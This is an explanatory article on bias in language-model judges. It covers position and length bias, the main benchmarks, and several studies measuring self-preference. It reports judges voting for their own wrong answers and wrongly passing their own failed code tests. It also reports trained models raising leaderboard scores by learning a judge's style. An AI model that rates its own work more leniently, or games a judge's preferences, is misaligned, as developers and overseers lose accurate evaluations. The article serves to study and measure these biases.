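# Self-preference, length bias and preference leakage in language-model judges

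## What is a language-model judge?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Researchers and developers use judges to rank models on public leaderboards, to check whether a change in training helped, and to pick training examples for the next model. Judges are fast and cheap, and they now do much of the grading that people used to do. But they can be biased toward their own text, text from models that learned from them, and answers that are long or full of headings and lists, so a model can rise on a leaderboard without improving.

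A program can grade some answers, for example by checking a multiplication or running code against tests. But most requests to a chat assistant are for things like a letter, a summary or advice, which can be good in many different ways. Older automatic metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, so they are little use when two good letters may share hardly a phrase. People can grade such answers, but this is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using a language model as the judge instead, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4. Another motive for the study was that users strongly preferred chat-trained models to the base models they were built from, even though the two scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge.

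### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In an invented example, the prompt is "Write a two-sentence note telling my neighbor that their dog barks at night." Answer A is two polite sentences, and Answer B is five warmer sentences that include the name of a dog trainer.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives the prompt and both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. It might choose A for keeping to two sentences, or B for its warmth. In single-answer scoring, the judge receives one answer at a time and gives it a number. It might give A 8 out of 10 and, in a separate call, give B the same score. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion in a list. For example, it might check whether the note has two sentences, mentions that the barking happens at night, and is polite. Answer A gets three yeses and answer B gets two.

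Each format has drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair soon requires a great many judgments. Single scores avoid this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that they may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. A rubric shows the basis for a verdict, but someone has to write the criteria, and anything missing from them is not assessed.

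A judge can also grade against a reference answer, which helps when answers are either right or wrong. On ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then used its own solution as the reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, so the wrong answers it was grading had misled it.

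### Win rates, answer order and gold labels

Leaderboards that use pairwise comparison usually avoid the explosion of pairs by setting every model against one fixed opponent, the baseline model. The result is a win rate: the share of comparisons, or the average probability, in which the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

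win rate(m, b) = 100 × average over prompts x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

where z_m and z_b are the answers of the model m and the baseline b, and f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts, the win rate is 60%. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping model and baseline turns 60% into 40%. A win rate is therefore always relative to an opponent, and also to a judge, since another judge would supply another f.

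Position bias is a judge's tendency, when comparing two answers, to prefer the one shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases and favored whichever answer came first in 30%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 23.8% and favored the first answer in 75%. This test is hard because even people could not always have told the answers apart, so the rates probably overstate position bias for answers that clearly differ in quality.

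The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. In the strict version, an answer must win both times. If the judge picks answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, the result is a tie. Other benchmarks average the two verdicts. A third method judges each pair once, in random order. Individual verdicts are still skewed, but the skew cancels out over many prompts. None of these methods corrects a preference for length or for a familiar style, because those preferences don't depend on the order of the answers.

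We need a gold label, which is a verdict taken as correct, to show that a judge is wrong and doesn't just disagree with another judge. A program can supply this label for code or arithmetic. For the note to the neighbor, the label would have to come from people or from other judges that are not being tested, and it would only be as reliable as they are.

### What the 2023 study found

Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with human raters. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters in 85% of cases, and the raters agreed with one another in 81%. This result did much to win acceptance for model judges.

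The 85% agreement figure rests on 859 of 1,343 votes, because the calculation drops ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where chance would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Developers more often want to compare two versions of the same model, which is one of the harder, closely matched cases.

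The same study named two further biases. The researchers tested for verbosity bias, more commonly called length bias, by crudely padding 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer as better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. The study also looked for "self-enhancement bias", an early name for self-preference. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the effect was real.

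### Four benchmarks

MT-Bench, from the same 2023 study, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 replies out of 10, and the benchmark reports the average. GPT-4 scored its own replies 8.99 on average, which left little room for better models to score higher. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, compared 20 leading models and found that MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of the model pairs with confidence. Papers such as *S-SPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method, still report MT-Bench scores.

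Chatbot Arena ranks models by human votes rather than with a model judge. A visitor types a question, two models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings converts into an expected win rate. Designers of automatic benchmarks try to match its ranking because the votes come from people, although Dubois and colleagues called it a silver standard and noted that voters, too, may go by surface features. The site was renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. Later that year, the company behind it reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. It has also added leaderboards for factual accuracy and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps.

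AlpacaEval is a quick substitute for such voting. It has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into the demonstration site of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. In version 2, the judge and the baseline are both the gpt-4-1106-preview release of GPT-4 Turbo (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*). The judge sees the two answers in random order and returns a probability. Tatsu Lab, which makes the benchmark, warned early on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that GPT-4 and Claude may favor longer outputs and models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs. Since 2024 the leaderboard has also given a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

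According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official AlpacaEval table has not been updated since 27 December 2024 and contains none of the leading models of 2026. OpenAI has also shut off its judge, gpt-4-1106-preview. A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* gives the shutdown date as 26 March 2026, though a later company list gave 23 October. Researchers still use AlpacaEval, sometimes with a substitute judge. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses GPT-4o and warns that its win rates are therefore not comparable with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers.

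To build Arena-Hard-Auto, Li and colleagues sorted 200,000 user queries from Chatbot Arena into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each query for qualities such as specificity, complexity and the need for expert knowledge. They then took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares two answers on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model and costs about $20. On the 20 models that MT-Bench barely separated, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs.

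The first version used the GPT-4 of March 2023 as the baseline. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that version 2.0 uses OpenAI's o3-mini instead, and that its documentation names Google's Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1. Benchmarks of this kind depend on commercial models that their makers withdraw after a few years, and scores from before and after a change of judge are not directly comparable.

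### How judges enter training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to make such answers more probable. People can write the answers, but often another model does, and the data is then called synthetic. The model that writes the data is called the generator, and the model trained on it is called the student.

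The next stage is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains on these pairs directly. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage so that the new model does not drift too far. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score answers, then trained the chat model to produce answers with high scores. Both approaches require a person or a model to choose the better answer, and a language-model judge often does this.

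A small amount of such training can greatly change the score a judge gives a model. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. Its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Part of the MT-Bench gain was surely real, since people also dislike a raw model's rambling answers, but Zheng and colleagues described the model as learning a style that GPT-4 prefers.

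A single win rate is limited evidence of improvement, because gains judged on one benchmark do not always carry over to another. *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated public models that an earlier project had built from Llama 3 8B with several preference-training methods. These methods had appeared to improve the model on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. On two versions of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge, they all scored below the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The tests use different prompts, opponents and judges, so the reversal cannot be attributed specifically to the judge.

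The same judge may thus both choose a project's training data and score the result. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same 500 Arena-Hard prompts with the same answers and instructions. The overall score moved by about one point, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (win, tie or loss) between any two runs. These changes mostly cancelled out. A judge can be consistent enough to rank two models but too inconsistent to label single answers for preference training.

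Noise of that sort averages out over enough prompts, but bias does not. Bias matters most when the same model labels the training data and judges the result, because the student can then raise its score by learning that judge's preferences. Some projects use different models for the two jobs. In *S-SPPO*, a small preference model called PairRM labels the training answers, and GPT-4 models judge the outcome on AlpacaEval. In *AERO* (2026), one reward model supplies the training labels and also scores the main evaluation, with AlpacaEval as an outside check. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, GPT-4o is the teacher during training, the judge afterwards, and one of the opponents the trained model is compared against.

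## How can self-preference be told apart from a better answer?

A judge that picks its own answer may be right. Strong models are often used as judges, and they also tend to write good answers, so even a fair one would often choose its own. To show self-preference, which means rating one's own answers higher than their quality warrants, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge being tested. Zheng and colleagues used human votes for this in 2023, but the differences they found were small and their data too limited to settle the question. They noted that a controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard.

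Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, put the problem in a formula:

probability that the judge picks its own answer = σ(δ + b)

In this model, a judge picks its own answer over an opponent's with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better its answer really is, b is its bias toward its own text, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. A fair judge (b = 0) whose answer is much better than its opponent's (δ = 2) will pick its own answer 88% of the time, while a biased judge (b = 0.4) whose answer is no better (δ = 0) will pick its own only 60% of the time. How often a judge picks its own answer is therefore not enough to show whether it is biased.

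### Raw self-win rates

The simplest measure is the raw self-win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, calculated it for eight recent models. Each model answered 620 medical questions from practicing US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, and Qwen 3.5 122B did so in 30.2%. But the eight judges also put the Opus answer first in 69.3% of their rankings, and the Qwen answer first in 0.4%. The researchers then compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank other judges gave that answer. The two models were similar on this measure, with Opus ranking its answers 0.97 positions higher than the other judges did and Qwen 0.73 positions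 higher.

Raw scores have the same weakness. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models each repeatedly choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and then had every model score all the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores, and controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the study found an average advantage of 0.003 points for a judge's own selections. This shows that a one-point gap can come from quality alone, though the result may not extend to ordinary answers, because a list of ingredients carries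 no writing style.

### Gold labels from a program

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks where a program can check which answers are correct. They are 500 math problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the programming tasks of MBPP+, where a program runs each solution against tests. The eleven judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to give a verdict without reasoning first.

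The study kept the raw self-win rate and added two measures based only on pairs where exactly one answer is correct. The legitimate share is how often the judge's own answer was correct when the judge picked it. Harmful self-preference is how often the judge picked its own answer when only the opponent's was correct.

Much of the self-preference was legitimate. Models that solved more of the problems picked their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tests), but they also judged more accurately. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 55.2% of all MATH500 comparisons. When only one answer was correct and it picked its own, it was right 97.3% of the time. This legitimate share was about 85% on the other two tests.

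The harmful rate is how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and its opponent's is right. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 86.2% on MATH500, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on MBPP+. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had a harmful rate of 29.5% on MATH500. On MATH500 and MMLU, models that were better at the task tended to have higher harmful rates.

The 86.2% average is less reliable than it looks because it gives all seven opponents equal weight. The rate was 100% against each of the five weaker opponents but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral-Small. A model like Llama-3.2-1B seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of those perfect scores may be based on only a few problems. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, they had only 20 wrong answers for this judge on MATH500.

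### Gold labels from other judges

A program can't determine which of two letters is better, so for open-ended tasks Chen, Wang and colleagues used three other models as gold judges. These were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none from the same family as any judge in the main tests. The researchers took 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (which tests whether answers repeat common falsehoods) and a German-to-English translation test. Their DBG score, for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge", is the win rate a model gives itself minus the win rate the gold judges give it. A positive score indicates self-preference.

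Subtracting the gold win rate can change the verdict on a judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. That looks like mild self-preference by Qwen, but the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave itself 93.0% against the same Llama model, and the gold judges gave it 92.4%, so it overrated itself by only 0.6 percentage points.

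Small models overrated themselves far more. The Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters did so by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models show less self-preference and make better judges. The evidence from commercial models was weaker. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answer in 96.6% of the comparisons it decided, while the gold judges preferred Haiku's answer 88.0% of the time. The 96.6% figure excludes the more than 45% of prompts on which Haiku's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

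The gold judges' own biases must be small or cancel out, or the subtraction will replace one bias with another. As a check, people compared answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B to 100 prompts. They gave the larger model a win rate of 63%, and the gold judges gave it 66%. On single prompts, people and the gold judges agreed 74% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance. This is not far below the 81% agreement among human raters in the MT-Bench study. The overall win rates match better than the single verdicts because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Gold labels of this kind are therefore more trustworthy for an average over hundreds of prompts than for deciding which individual answers are better.

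### Splitting the bias in two

The two 2025 studies seem to disagree. One found that stronger models cling more to their wrong answers, and the other found that larger models overrate themselves less. Both can be true, because the second measure also depends on how often the judge's answer is worse in the first place. A formula from Roytburg and colleagues makes this clear:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × harmful self-preference − accuracy × (1 − deserved self-preference)

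Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the gold label marks the judge's own answer as better. Harmful self-preference is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and deserved self-preference is the same probability when its answer is better. The first half of the formula measures votes the judge wrongly gives its own answer, and the second half measures votes it wrongly withholds from its own answer.

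In an invented example, a judge's own answer is better than the alternative in 70% of comparisons. The judge votes for its own answer 90% of the time when it is better (the deserved rate) and 40% of the time when it is worse. Its unearned credit, from votes for its own worse answers, is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Its missed credit, from votes against its own better answers, is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The bias is the difference, 0.05, so the judge gives itself a win rate of 75% instead of 70%. If the deserved rate falls to 80%, the missed credit rises to 0.14 and the bias becomes −0.02. The judge then appears to slightly underrate its own answers, although it still votes for its worse answers 40% of the time.

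The formula can also report a large bias for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad and picks at random. Such a judge's harmful and deserved rates are both 0.5. If its own answers are better in only 10% of comparisons, its bias is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, which looks like strong self-preference. If its answers are better in 90%, the bias is −0.40, although the judge is still picking at random. The 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B are about what one would expect from a weak model that guesses while competing against a far stronger one.

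For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues study harmful self-preference on its own, as Chen, Wei and colleagues did. But the rate of harmful self-preference can also mislead. Suppose a judge answers 398 for 17 × 24, while its opponent correctly answers 408. If the judge then votes for 398, it may be favoring its own text, or it may be bad at this multiplication and would vote for 398 whoever had written it.

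### Would the judge accept another model's mistake?

Roytburg and colleagues built a control to separate these two explanations. For each prompt where the judge's answer lost to an opponent's, they looked for other models whose answers had lost to the same opponent's answer. They then ran the comparison again with one of those answers in place of the judge's own:

1. The judge compares its own wrong answer with the opponent's correct one, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for its own.
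2. The judge compares another model's wrong answer with the same correct one, and they record the probability that it votes for the wrong answer. If several other models also failed, they average the results.
3. They subtract the second probability from the first.

The difference is how much more often a judge votes for an answer because it is the judge's own. Suppose the judge in the multiplication example votes for its own wrong answer, 398, 60% of the time and for another model's wrong answer 55% of the time. Self-preference accounts for 5 percentage points, and the other 55 are ordinary bad judging. Both comparisons use the same prompt, so the question is equally hard in each.

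The researchers applied this control to reproductions of four earlier projects: the two 2025 studies above, Panickssery and colleagues' experiments on news summaries, and Mahbub and Feng's experiments on reading comprehension. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, they report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The harmful rates in this study differ from those of Chen, Wei and colleagues partly because this study averages probabilities instead of counting final picks.

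The paper's main result is worded in several ways, and the abstract can even be read as saying that the surviving cases make up 89.6% of the bias. The results table is clearer, with 54 rows, one for each judge on each dataset. Without the four rows for news summaries, the average reduction is 89.6%, which leaves the 10.4%. Over the same 50 rows, the harmful rate averaged about 39% and the surplus about 5 percentage points. The table below averages those rows by task, weighting judges equally.

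| Task | Judges or rows | Average harmful rate | Average surplus over control | Rows with a significant surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (MATH500) | 11 | 39% | 2 points | 2 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 11 | 49% | 7 points | 7 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 11 | 33% | 4 points | 7 |
| Open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 38% | 7 points | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 32% | 5 points | 3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 3 | 35% | 11 points | 3 |
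| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −3 points | 1 |
| News summaries | 4 | 48% | −21 points | 0 |

A statistically significant surplus remained in 28 of the 54 rows, and the surplus was zero or negative in 21. Qwen2.5-0.5B was among the judges whose apparent bias vanished. On AlpacaEval, it voted for its own worse answers 49.8% of the time, and its surplus was −0.2 points, as the coin-toss explanation predicts.

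The control also changed which judges looked worst. On the code tasks, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest harmful rate of the eleven judges (50.1%) but a surplus of −0.4 points. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest harmful rates (25.8%) but the largest surplus, 10.3 points.

### The cases that survive

Some of the remaining surpluses are large. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 points above the control. Qwen2.5-72B did so 62.0% of the time on the same test, 19.3 points above the control. On AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B's rate was 43.5%, with a surplus of 22.9 points. These models are fairly capable, so the results do not support the idea that self-preference is just a weakness of small judges.

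Llama 3.3 70B very probably does favor its own wrong answers on MMLU, but perhaps by half as much as the overall surplus of 23.3 in the paper's main table. The paper also lists the surplus against each of the seven opponents, and for Llama these figures range from −2.2 to 24.5 and average about 12. The overall surplus could be 23.3 only if nearly all the cases came from a single opponent. For Qwen2.5-72B, the separate figures average about 20, close to the overall 19.3.

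Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of the surplus. On the code tasks, Llama-3.1-8B had a significant surplus of 1.0 point, which would hardly matter in practice. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of 9.4 points, which narrowly missed significance because it was based on only 29 wrong answers. Strong models, which people would most want to use as judges, have the least data because they make few mistakes on these tasks. With 54 significance tests at the usual 5% threshold, two or three could also come out significant by chance.

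### Are the matched answers equally bad?

Two wrong answers may not be equally persuasive. One solution may be careful until a slip in the last line, while another is nonsense from the start, and a fair judge might well prefer the careful one. The surplus will therefore overstate self-preference if the judge's own wrong answers are usually better than the ones they are matched with, and understate it if they are usually worse.

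Roytburg and colleagues checked whether strong judges were matched with strong models, and found a correlation of 0.85 between a judge's win rate and the average win rate of the models matched with it. This rules out a gross mismatch overall. It is less reassuring about the best models in the group, because they have few or no equals to be matched with and they have some of the largest surpluses.

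The researchers also tried two stricter ways of matching on the math, code and multiple-choice tests. One used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The average surplus was then about 2 points for Llama 3.3 70B (standard error 3) and about 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B (standard error 4). The other used only models that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. In the multiplication example, both answers would have to be 398. The surplus was then about 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B and about 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. The second comparison is more informative because the judge can't be preferring its own conclusion when both answers reach the same one. The surplus must come from the wording or the reasoning, although the cause could still be better writing and not familiarity. The two rules give different enough results that a single figure for any one judge deserves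 little weight.

Poor matching may have skewed the news-summary results in the other direction. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. Self-dislike seems an unlikely explanation, because the summaries matched with GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Some of those summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, even though they lost to the same opponent.

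A judge might also favor answers from other models in its own family. If the matched answers included some of these, the control would underestimate self-preference. Excluding them barely changed the results.

### What if the gold label is wrong?

For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, a program decides which answer is correct. For AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues used a majority vote of the same three gold judges as Chen, Wang and colleagues. For the news summaries, they used GPT-5. The three gold judges disagreed on a fair number of prompts, with agreement between pairs of 0.60 to 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

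Suppose the gold judges wrongly mark a good answer as the loser because it is short. If the model that wrote the answer then picks it as the winner, the study counts a correct verdict as harmful self-preference. The control removes this error only if the matched answer was also mislabeled. If the matched answer really was worse, the judge's fair preference for its own good answer is counted in the surplus. All three gold judges could also share a bias toward length or formatting, which a majority vote would not correct.

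This makes the 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval less certain than the 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, even though the Gemma figure is based on 324 losing answers and the Qwen figure on only 50. Roytburg and colleagues recommend collecting human labels, which would help settle the open-ended cases.

### Does the cause matter?

The control tests why a judge favors its own answers, but a developer may care more about the effect on scores. When a judge votes for its own wrong answer 65% of the time, its model gains points it did not earn, whether the cause is favoritism or a shared mistake. In the multiplication example, a judge that gets 398 will reward every model that answers 398, including itself, even if its surplus over the control is zero.

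The right remedy depends on the cause. If a judge picks 398 only because it fails to detect the error, a more capable judge or a reference solution should help, and hiding or disguising the author would achieve little. If the judge picks its own 398 but not another model's, the problem lies in how it responds to its own text. For the judges in this study, most of the measured harm came from failing to detect errors. A smaller part, concentrated in certain models and tasks, seems to come from how judges respond to their own text.

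## How strongly do recent judges favor their own answers?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how strongly judges favor their own answers, and some find judges that prefer other models' answers. Much of this variation comes from differences in the studies' tasks, scoring formats and gold labels.

### Choosing between equally good answers

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge has no reason to prefer its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, built a test on this idea. Twenty models each answered 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, and two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to a prompt as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. They then measured self-preference in three steps:

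1. The judge compares its own answer with an equally good one from another model, once in each order. The researchers count how often it picks its own both times.
2. The judge compares two equally good answers from other models, again in both orders. The researchers name one of these answers in advance as the target and count how often the judge picks it both times.
3. They subtract the second rate from the first.

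LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score of the twenty models, +0.307. It picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, from rates of 19.3% and 42.2%. Eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three scored near zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.151 here, although it favored its own wrong answers on MMLU in the study by Roytburg and colleagues.

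The subtraction does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Under their definition, each pair of other models' answers counts twice, with each answer serving once as the target. The second rate is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge keeps its verdict when the order changes, so it is at most 50%. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them could pick its own answer nearly every time in step 1 and get a high score, even though it would treat anyone's long answer the same way. LongCat's score may partly reflect a preference of this kind, and Claude's may reflect a preference for something its own answers lack.

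The subtraction corrects for judges that choose by position. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the three models near zero, picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the target just as rarely. Its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order of the answers, so its score of −0.001 is not evidence that it judges fairly.

The results also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores determined which answers counted as equal in quality. Their scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 in over half of all cases, so they often disagreed by more than the cutoff. Three experts also sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs, which is reasonable because the researchers deliberately chose close cases. A bias shared by both scoring models would distort the results more than random error would. If both underrated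 LongCat's answers, the answers they labeled as equal to LongCat's would be worse, and LongCat would be right to prefer its own. With cutoffs from 0 to 0.75, LongCat's result stayed between +0.27 and +0.34 and Claude's between −0.23 and −0.20, but varying the cutoff would not reveal a shared bias.

Seven of the twenty judges also failed a basic competence test, choosing the better answer in fewer than 80 of 100 pairs whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, got only 55 and 51 right. These are capable models, so the likely cause is the prompt, which required a single letter and no explanation. Of the thirteen judges that passed, six favored their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavored them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between.

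### Passing one's own failed tests

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, so they did not need equally good answers. One of their sources was LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests. They asked twelve judges whether each model's code passed each of 5,685 tests across 177 problems, and got the gold labels by running the code.

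Their measure uses only tests that the code fails. It takes the share of these that a judge wrongly passes when the code is its own, and divides it by the average share for code from models outside the judge's family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the code is its own. The division prevents a judge that is lenient with every model from looking biased. The table gives the results for six of the judges.

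| Judge | Own failed tests wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failed tests wrongly passed | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 16 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 point |

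GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high partly because it almost never wrongly passed other models' code, which made the denominator small. Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio than GPT-oss-120B but a larger difference in percentage points.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its overall accuracy could be this high because its own code failed only 337 tests, about 5.8% of the total. It wrongly passed 128 of those failures (38%), which would raise its benchmark score by about 2.2 points. GPT-5's 1.9% error rate would give a model that failed half the tests about 1 point, so GPT-5's advantage over such a model is only about a point. The 38% matters much more to a developer who asks GPT-5 to find bugs in code that GPT-5 wrote.

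Good programmers tend to make subtle mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot. To test this explanation, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, and recalculated the ratios within each group. If difficulty were the whole explanation, every ratio would be close to 1. Five of the groups contained failures by GPT-5. Its ratio was between 7 and 15 in four of them, including 8.9 in the hardest. In the easiest of the five, the ratio was zero because GPT-5 wrongly passed none of its own failed tests. GPT-oss-120B's ratio ranged from zero in its easiest group to 8.4 in its second hardest, but did not rise steadily with difficulty.

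A stricter check used only tests that both GPT-5 and one strong rival had failed. GPT-5's ratio fell to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rival and to 12.3 with Qwen3 235B. Difficulty therefore accounts for only part of the original ratio of 20. GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it, so the rest is not necessarily favoritism.

The effect was much weaker on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas" that a program can check. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.47, based on only 32 failed instructions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53. The open-weight judges also compared whole answers in pairs on the same prompts, and they showed considerably stronger self-preference there than when they checked criteria.

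### Shifts on a medical benchmark

Pombal and colleagues also measured how much self-preference changes scores on HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of these criteria concern qualities such as tone, which no program can check, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as the gold label. For each judge, they took the score it gave a model, subtracted the score based on the majority vote, and then subtracted the judge's average deviation across all twelve models. The result measures how much more leniently the judge scores that model than it scores the twelve models on average.

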